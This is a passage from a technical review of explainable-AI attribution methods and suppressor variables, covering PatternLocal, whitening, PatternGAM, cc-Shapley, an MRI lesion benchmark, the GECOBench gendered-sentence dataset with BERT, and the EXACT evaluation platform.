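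For every combination of task, background and signal weight, the researchers tried 200 configurations of each adjustable method and kept the one whose maps had the best EMD on the validation images, computed with the ground-truth masks. A hospital has no such masks, so it could not choose the settings this way, including the neighbourhood width, which determines how much of the suppressor remains. The researchers searched widths from 0.5 to 30. By a rough estimate, two typical benchmark images are 15 to 20 apart, so the search could select a neighbourhood containing nearly the whole dataset.

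The tuning gave the methods unequal room to improve, although the paper presents it as a way to make the comparison fair. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, although one of them, λ, has no effect on the scores in the main experiments. LIME had one, which PatternLocal shares, and gradients, DeepLift and guided backpropagation had none. For Integrated Gradients, the search covered the number of steps and the integration rule but not the baseline, which usually matters far more.

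PatternLocal did less well on brain scans with artificial lesions. The researchers divided each scan into patches for LIME and PatternLocal, while the other methods scored single pixels. The table converts the published errors into the scores used for XAI-TRIS, where higher is better:

| Method | IMA, whole map | EMD score, whole map | IMA, top scores only | EMD score, top scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
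| PatternLocal | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Laplace filter | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

On whole maps, PatternLocal and LIME came last on both scores. The researchers then kept only importance values above 0.9 out of 1, arguing that many moderately important patches had worsened the two methods' scores. PatternLocal now had the best EMD score, but Integrated Gradients still had a far higher IMA, though its IMA varied enormously between scans. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperformed existing methods on both benchmarks.

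The abstract of the conference version adds a test on recordings of electrical brain activity from people imagining movements, and describes the maps as physiologically plausible. Nobody knows the correct map for these recordings, so the test relies on the kind of expert judgment the benchmarks were built to replace.

### Whitening the data before training

Suppressors depend on correlation between features, so another approach is to remove the correlation before training the model. Whitening replaces the features x with new features z = Wx that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Infinitely many matrices W achieve this, because rotating whitened data leaves them white. In the whitening study, Clark and colleagues compared five transformations that keep one new feature for each original pixel, so that a map of the new features can still be displayed as an image:

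- Sphering uses W = Cov(x)^(−1/2), which keeps the new features as close as possible to the old ones.
- Symmetric orthogonalisation starts from the average products of the features instead of their covariances. For centred data the two are the same, but the study's version also rescales the features.
- Optimal signal preservation works with correlations, so that features with a large variance don't dominate.
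- Cholesky whitening goes through the features in order. It rescales the first, removes from the second whatever the first can predict, and continues in this way to the last.
- Partial regression predicts each feature from all the others and keeps the remainder. The remainders can still be correlated, so this is not whitening in the strict sense.

Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation brought scores on the 8 by 8 CORR images close to those on the WHITE images, averaged over sixteen attribution methods. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped in some cases, but less than the other three. Even the best transformations clearly improved scores for only some methods and models, and did little for others.

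The table shows what happens to the suppressor in the two-feature model, using the same numbers as before (s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5, c = 0.8) and scaling all features to variance 1. The weight column gives the new second feature's share of the best classifier's total absolute weight, and the last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only this feature.

| Transformation | New second feature | Share of weight | Accuracy from it alone |
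|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41x₂ | 35% | 50% |
| Sphering | 1.64x₂ − 0.32x₁ | 28% | 63% |
| Optimal signal preservation | 1.61x₂ − 0.24x₁ | 22% | 60% |
| Cholesky, x₁ first | 1.67x₂ − 0.47x₁ | 39% | 70% |
| Cholesky, x₂ first | 1.41x₂ | 0% | 50% |
| Partial regression | 1.67x₂ − 0.47x₁ | 0% | 70% |

Sphering subtracts some of x₁ from x₂ to make the two uncorrelated. Because x₁ contains the signal, the new second feature also contains some of it, with the sign reversed, so the former suppressor becomes informative.

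This is true of whitening in general. Once the covariance matrix is the identity, the best linear classifier's weights are proportional to the difference between the class averages, so a feature has a weight only if it carries signal, and none of the new features is a suppressor. But a doctor looking at the map would still see importance where the original x₂ was and draw the same wrong conclusion.

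Clark and colleagues derive formulas for these weights and conclude from the non-zero values that whitening fails to remove the suppressor. That holds for the original feature, but the whitened feature contains some of the signal, so it should have a non-zero weight. In the benchmark, whitening likewise spreads some of a figure's signal to neighbouring pixels, and the scores count importance there as an error because the mask still shows the original figure.

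Cholesky whitening removes the suppressor if x₂ comes first. The first new feature is then x₂ alone, and the second is proportional to x₁ − 1.01x₂. This is the same combination that the best classifier uses, so all the weight goes to the second feature.

The study's appendix gives different weights for this order, −2cs₁/(s₂√(1 + s₁²(1 − c²))) for x₁ and 2/s₂ for x₂. These cannot be correct, because when the noise terms are uncorrelated (c = 0), they give all the weight to the suppressor and none to the informative feature. Swapping the two features in the covariance matrix but not in the class averages produces the printed weights.

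Choosing the right order is hard in practice because it requires knowing which features are suppressors. For the images, the researchers used a single order, row by row from the top left corner. They point out that this is one of an enormous number of possible orders, which may explain the method's poor scores.

Partial regression and Cholesky whitening with x₁ first produce the same second feature but different first features. After partial regression, the first feature is the remainder of x₁, which is already free of predictable noise, so the second adds nothing and the best classifier gives it no weight.

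For the best linear classifier, this result holds for any number of features, although Clark and colleagues expect it to fail with more than two. The remainders are r = D·Cov(x)⁻¹·x, where D is a diagonal matrix that only rescales them. A classifier that computes the same output from r has the weights D⁻¹·Cov(x)·w. Apart from the rescaling, these weights are the activation pattern, which is zero for every suppressor.

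Partial regression probably scores poorly on the images for a different reason. The noise in the small CORR images is so smooth that the other pixels predict each pixel almost perfectly. The regression also removes the signal that the pixels of a figure share, which leaves little for a model to learn from. Three of the four tasks are also non-linear, so the algebra doesn't apply to them.

### Additive models

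Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extended the activation pattern to a class of models that many people regard as interpretable without any attribution method. A generalised additive model is a sum of curves, one for each feature:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Users commonly plot each curve and read it as the feature's relation to the target. A suppressor can mislead them, as in a linear model. Suppose x₁ = y + d² and x₂ = d, where the noise d is independent of the target y. The model x₁ − x₂² recovers y exactly. Its plot for x₂ is a downward parabola, which suggests that y tends to be higher when x₂ is near zero, although x₂ and y are independent.

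PatternGAM fits a separate generative model for each feature, which describes how the feature varies with the model's output. In the example, the output equals y and x₂ doesn't vary with y, so x₂ gets no importance. The linear activation pattern would also give x₂ zero importance, but it can only detect linear relations, so it could miss an informative feature with a curved relation to the target.

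Additive models contain no interactions between features, so they avoid the main weakness of one-at-a-time methods. But without interactions, a plain additive model of the pixels cannot solve XOR, so PatternGAM doesn't address the problem that PatternNet and PatternLocal were meant to address.

### Shapley values with a causal graph

Martin and Haufe argue that no combination of data and model can remove the problem in general, because suppression depends on what causes what. Their method, causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley), therefore requires a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

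Cc-Shapley makes one change to ordinary Shapley values. When it scores a feature Xⱼ, it treats the features revealed before it, called the context S, as if someone had set them by hand, which Martin and Haufe write as do(S):

importance of Xⱼ in context S = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The final score averages this over all possible contexts, with the usual Shapley weights. Setting a feature by hand cuts it off from its usual causes. In the breakfast example, if we observe a glucose reading of 130, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it could explain the reading. If we write 130 into the record ourselves, neither breakfast nor diabetes caused the reading, so the size of the breakfast gives us no information about diabetes.

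For that glucose reading of 130, the figures in the simulation give the following scores:

| Carbohydrate intake | Probability of diabetes | Shapley: glucose | Shapley: intake | cc-Shapley: glucose | cc-Shapley: intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 93% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 85 | 0.5% | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0 |

The information about the breakfast still determines whether the glucose reading counts for or against diabetes, but cc-Shapley credits this effect to the reading. As a result, the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction. For the patient with an intake of 35, the probability rises by 0.78, from 15% to 93%, but the cc-Shapley scores add up to only 0.41.

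The method can also distinguish the gene example from the faulty-device example, even though their data are identical, because their graphs differ. Suppose the first feature is 1, the second is 0 and the person has the disease. If both features are genes that cause the disease, each gets a score of 0.25. If they are the device's report and the coin toss, the report gets 0.25 and the coin toss gets 0.

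Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives zero to any feature with no open path to the target in the graph. Setting other features by hand only removes arrows, so it cannot open a closed path. The proof implies the SAP as long as every open path in the graph produces a statistical association. The two genes break this condition because their effects cancel out when each gene is considered alone. They still receive importance, which is the better outcome for a geneticist.

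In a second simulation, a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, and diabetes and BMI both affect two blood sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective. The cc-Shapley value of BMI equals its plain association with diabetes, about +0.14 for a BMI of 35. Martin and Haufe also applied both methods to measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. The protein PKC had a slightly positive association with the target protein. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. This result agrees with the theory, but the real protein data have no correct scores to compare it against.

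### What each method needs

| Method | What it explains | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | One prediction of a neural network | Training data, access to the network's neurons, a signal in fixed places |
| PatternLocal | One prediction of any model | Training data similar to the input, aligned inputs, a suitable neighbourhood width |
| Whitening | A new model trained on transformed data | Training data, aligned inputs, retraining |
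| PatternGAM | An additive model | Data to fit each feature to the output |
| cc-Shapley | The best possible prediction of the target, whatever model is in use | A causal graph, few features |

Inputs are aligned if the same feature means the same thing in every example. Standardised brain scans come close, since a given pixel shows roughly the same area in each patient. In holiday photographs, a given pixel may show sky in one picture and a face in the next, so its covariance with the model's output means little. The PatternLocal paper lists the need for aligned inputs as a limitation, along with the need for training data that a hospital may not be allowed to share.

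Martin and Haufe rule out ordinary images for cc-Shapley because a causal graph needs variables with a fixed meaning. Computing time would also rule them out, because the method fits two models for every subset of the other features. Each feature has 128 such subsets when there are eight features, and about 9 × 10¹⁸ when there are 64, the number of pixels in the smallest XAI-TRIS images.

Cc-Shapley does not show what a particular model relies on, as the other methods try to do, because Martin and Haufe define it with the true target instead of a trained model's output. Two banks with the same customer data would therefore get the same scores, even if one bank's model relied on income and the other's on postcode. Martin and Haufe mention that the model's output could replace the target, but warn that suppressors could then receive importance again.

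## Brain scans and text with known important features

The XAI-TRIS research group has also built benchmarks from real brain scans and real sentences. The researchers change only the part that determines the class, so the ground-truth mask contains the changed pixels or words. However, they don't know the exact statistical properties of the background. For CORR images, a formula gives the correlation between any two pixels, so they can calculate how much a suppressor would help an ideal classifier. No such formula exists for real brain scans or text.

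### Artificial lesions in real brains

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) described the benchmark earlier in a preprint with the same title. Each image is a 270-by-270-pixel horizontal slice through a brain, with three to five white spots at random places. The spots imitate white matter hyperintensities, which are lesions associated with ageing and neurodegenerative disease.

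The generating program smooths random noise, converts it to black and white, and keeps blobs of suitable shape. It selects them by compactness:

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle has a compactness of 1, and a bar about 5.7 times as long as it is wide has a compactness of 0.4. Images in one class contain only regular lesions (compactness above 0.8), and images in the other contain only irregular lesions (compactness below 0.4).

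The program also pastes the lesions onto a black image to obtain the mask. (The printed formula for the mask must be a mistake, because it includes every pixel whose lesion value differs from 1 or from 0, which is true of all pixels.) As in RIGID, the mask changes from image to image, and a single pixel gives very little information about the class.

Because all the lesions in an image are of one kind, a network can classify the image from just one of them. Oliveira and colleagues score the maps by top-k precision, which penalises a map for omitting the others. If an image has four lesions of equal size and the network relies on one, a correct map may score little more than 0.25. The maps did generally miss some of the lesions. This could be because the attribution methods failed or because the networks did not use those lesions. IMA would not have penalised the omissions.

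Healthy tissue can act as a suppressor if the tissue under a lesion still shows through. A network can then estimate that tissue from the surrounding pixels and better judge where the lesion ends. Oliveira and colleagues expect such suppressors to some extent but did not measure them. Their description leaves some doubt about how much tissue shows through. They describe multiplying the lesion image by the scan, which would turn everything outside the lesions black. Multiplying the scan by 1 plus the lesion value would instead give white lesions with visible tissue, and suppressors would then be likely.

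### How pre-training affects the maps

Hospitals rarely have enough labelled scans to train a large network from scratch, so developers often fine-tune a network that has already learned another task. They continue training some or all of its layers on the new task. Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the choice of the first task affects the maps. They used two versions of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. One had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other had learned to tell women's brains from men's on 24,924 slices without lesions.

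They fine-tuned both versions on lesion images to five degrees, from one block of layers to the whole network. For each degree, they trained 15 networks with different random seeds and kept the most accurate. They then applied seven attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and deconvolution, to the 2,371 test images that every network classified correctly.

All the networks exceeded 90% accuracy except those with the least fine-tuning. The ImageNet networks were consistently more accurate than the MRI networks. But when only one or two blocks had been fine-tuned on the lesion task, every explanation method produced worse maps for the ImageNet networks. Deconvolution's maps were especially poor, and the pixels it marked as important formed a regular grid over the whole brain.

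Overall, more accurate networks tended to have better maps. Oliveira and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with networks of similar accuracy, and those pre-trained on MRI had better maps with every method. But the ImageNet networks were usually more accurate, so matching the two groups probably meant choosing ImageNet networks whose training had gone relatively badly. The unmatched results with little fine-tuning are more convincing. In those results, the ImageNet networks were more accurate but still had worse maps, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

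Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet networks still contain detectors for things like cats and dogs, which disturb the maps. They also think the results challenge the common view that the early layers of a network work equally well for different kinds of images. That second conclusion doesn't follow if fine-tuning started at the input, as the paper's wording suggests, because the early layers would then have adapted to brain scans while the later, more specialised layers stayed frozen.

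The scores also ranged from very poor to very good across images, even for the same method and an accurate network. A radiologist can therefore infer little about a particular map from a method's good average score.

### PatternLocal and the edge filters on lesions

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses a smaller version of this dataset, with slices of 128 by 128 pixels. PatternLocal and LIME came last on these brain scans when scored over whole maps.

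The small dataset is one likely reason for the poor result. With only 2,500 training slices for 16,384 pixels, the two methods had to work with patches. If a lesion fills a third of a patch, even a map that picks exactly the right patch has an IMA of only a third. PatternLocal was at least more selective than LIME, giving an importance above 0.9 to an average of 2.5 patches per slice, compared with 4.5 for LIME.

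The edge filters worked well on some of the CORR images but badly on the brain scans. Almost none of their strongest responses fell on a lesion, because the brain has many edges of its own and lesions often have no clear outline.

This version of the dataset is a doubtful test of whether a method removes suppressors. According to the printed recipe, the program replaces the tissue inside a lesion with a uniform brightness of 0.5. Only the lesion's blurred rim can still contain some tissue, so the surrounding pixels have little noise to cancel.

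### Sentences that differ only in gendered words

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applies the same design to text. Its dataset, GECO, starts from 1,610 sentences in Wikipedia articles about the plots of popular classic books. Each sentence has a female, a male and a non-binary version, and the classifier must identify the version it is given. The researchers first tried to automate the labelling with GPT-4, but its results were inconsistent, so four people did it by hand.

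There are two datasets. In one, all the gendered words change, and in the other, only those that refer to the subject of the sentence:

| Version | All gendered words | Subject only |
|---|---|---|
| Female | She touches the heart of her aunt. | She touches the heart of her aunt. |
| Male | He touches the heart of his uncle. | He touches the heart of his aunt. |
| Non-binary | They touch the heart of their parent's sibling. | They touch the heart of their aunt. |

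The mask contains the gendered words that the researchers changed. For the female sentence, these are "she", "her" and "aunt" in the first dataset and only "she" and "her" in the second. A word that stays the same in all three versions occurs equally often in each class, so it is independent of the class. Each dataset has 4,830 sentences, including 966 for testing.

The non-binary version also changes "touches" to "touch", so the verb form helps to identify that class. However, the paper's example of the data format marks the verb "loves" as unimportant. If all the masks follow this example, a map that highlights the verb loses points even though the verb is associated with the target, as the SAP requires.

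Suppressors could occur in these sentences, but Wilming and colleagues did not build them in. When all the gendered words change, one pronoun is enough to identify the class, so an ideal classifier has no noise to remove. In the subject-only dataset, the unchanged "aunt" can mislead a classifier, and neutral words may help by showing who the subject is. A real network may also use neutral words to cancel their own effect on its internal summary of the sentence. Wilming and colleagues mention suppressors as one possible reason for low scores but did not test for them.

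### Correctness and bias in the text maps

The main classifier is BERT, a language model pre-trained on Wikipedia and other text. Its embedding layer turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers. Attention layers then combine information from the words, and a classification layer predicts the class. Wilming and colleagues trained different parts of BERT and compared the results with those of a small network without pre-training.

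| Model | Parts trained on GECO | Accuracy, all gendered words | Accuracy, subject only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ZS | None | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT-C | Classification layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT-CE | Classification layer, embeddings from scratch | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT-CEf | Classification layer, pre-trained embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT-CEfAf | Classification layer, pre-trained embeddings and attention | 99.7% | 98.8% |
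| OLA-CEA | Small one-layer attention network, from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Of the eight attribution methods tested, Integrated Gradients had the best IMA scores for all the BERT models, and LIME and GradientSHAP also did relatively well. LIME had failed on the XAI-TRIS images, where it had to fit coefficients for 4,096 pixels. Here it had to fit at most 30, one for each word or punctuation mark in the sentence.

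Most methods scored below 0.25 on the subject-only dataset and often scored higher on the other dataset. Mask size explains part of this gap. The example sentence has seven words and a full stop, so a random map would have an expected IMA of 0.25 with two words in the mask and about 0.38 with three.

No method matched a baseline that ignores the classifier. This baseline scores each word by the covariance between its weighted frequency and the true label, and uses the same scores for every sentence. It works well because a few words determine the class. But it describes the task and not BERT, so it serves only as an upper limit for this dataset.

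Training the embeddings improved the maps. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to gender bias that BERT had acquired from its original training text. For example, a biased model might treat "kitchen" as evidence for a female sentence, although the word appears equally often in all three GECO classes. The trained models had nearly equal accuracies on the dataset with all gendered words changed, so accuracy probably doesn't explain the improvement there. It might explain the improvement on the subject-only dataset, where accuracy ranged from 90.2% to 98.8% among the trained BERT models.

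The evidence for gender bias is still indirect. The score counts importance on "kitchen" and on a full stop as the same error, and several methods gave importance to the full stop in the paper's example sentence. Training the embeddings may simply make the pronouns stand out more. A more direct test would check whether stereotyped words lose more importance than other neutral words.

Fine-tuning more of the model did not always give better maps. On the dataset with all gendered words changed, BERT-CEfAf produced worse maps than BERT-CE and BERT-CEf, although Wilming and colleagues had fine-tuned both its embeddings and its attention layers. They used a learning rate of 0.000005 for this model and 0.01 for BERT-CEf. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, so the embeddings of BERT-CEfAf may hardly have changed.

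The small network had better maps than the BERT models overall, even though it was the least accurate trained model on the subject-only dataset. The link between accuracy and map quality in the MRI study therefore doesn't always hold. Wilming and colleagues use the small network as a reference without bias from pre-training. But it also has only one attention layer, so it mixes the words less than BERT does, and this alone could make its maps better.

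### A platform for testing new methods

Clark and colleagues designed EXACT, the Explainable AI Comparison Toolkit, so that other researchers could run tests of this kind. A user downloads the training data and a trained classifier, writes an attribution method in a template, and uploads the code. The platform runs the code on hidden test data, computes precision, the EMD score and IMA, and adds the results to a leaderboard. All submitted methods explain the same classifier, so differences in classifier accuracy or pre-training can't give one of them an advantage.

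Hiding the test masks does not prevent cheating, however. In LIN, MULT and XOR, the mask is the same for every image, so a program could return it without using the classifier. On the brain scans, a separate lesion detector could also get a high score without using the classifier. To catch this, someone would have to read the submitted code or test it on a classifier with random weights.

In 2024, EXACT was a prototype that Clark and colleagues had tested only on XAI-TRIS. They planned to add the linear benchmark and the brain scans, and later text and tables. They also announced a public server at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national metrology institute, but it is unclear whether it ever opened. The code is public, and the software index ecosyste.ms shows that work on it continued after the paper, apparently into mid-2025. The code is a modified copy of *evalXai*,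 an application by peschenbach that users run on their own computers.

### What a lesion or an edited sentence leaves out

The importance maps depend on the model in the realistic data, as they do in the artificial shapes. In all three settings, changing the network or how it was trained changed the maps considerably, sometimes with almost no change in accuracy. The rankings of the methods carry over less well from the artificial shapes to the realistic data, as the results for LIME, PatternLocal and the edge filters show.

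There is little evidence on whether the suppressor results carry over to the realistic benchmarks. XAI-TRIS has WHITE images as a comparison without suppressors, but neither realistic benchmark has an equivalent. Importance on healthy tissue could come from suppression, the visible structure of the brain or an imperfectly trained network. Placing the same lesions on a plain grey background would be a useful first test, although it would remove the visible structure along with the suppressors.

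Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between round and irregular lesions has no medical basis. Separating healthy from diseased brains would be a more natural task, but it is hard to say which pixels show that a brain is healthy. The lesions are also too bright for the T1-weighted images this benchmark uses. White matter hyperintensities look bright on T2-weighted images, but on T1-weighted images they usually look dark or are hard to see.

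Using young, healthy volunteers makes the mask reliable, because nothing outside the lesions depends on the class. In an older patient, disease or ageing may also have changed the rest of the brain. Those changes could be legitimate evidence for a diagnosis, but if the mask contained only the lesions, an explanation that highlighted them would be wrongly penalised. This benchmark also leaves out confounders that real scans can contain, such as differences between hospitals' scanners.

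GECO leaves out most of what makes text difficult. A single pronoun usually reveals the class, whereas in a film review, "good" means something different after "not". Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion, which considers one word at a time, does not cover such interactions. Their sentences could be adapted to test these interactions by making the class depend on whether the subject and the relative have the same gender. "She" with "aunt" and "he" with "uncle" would form one class, and the mixed pairs would form the other. The task would then be a text version of XOR, because neither word would reveal the class by itself.
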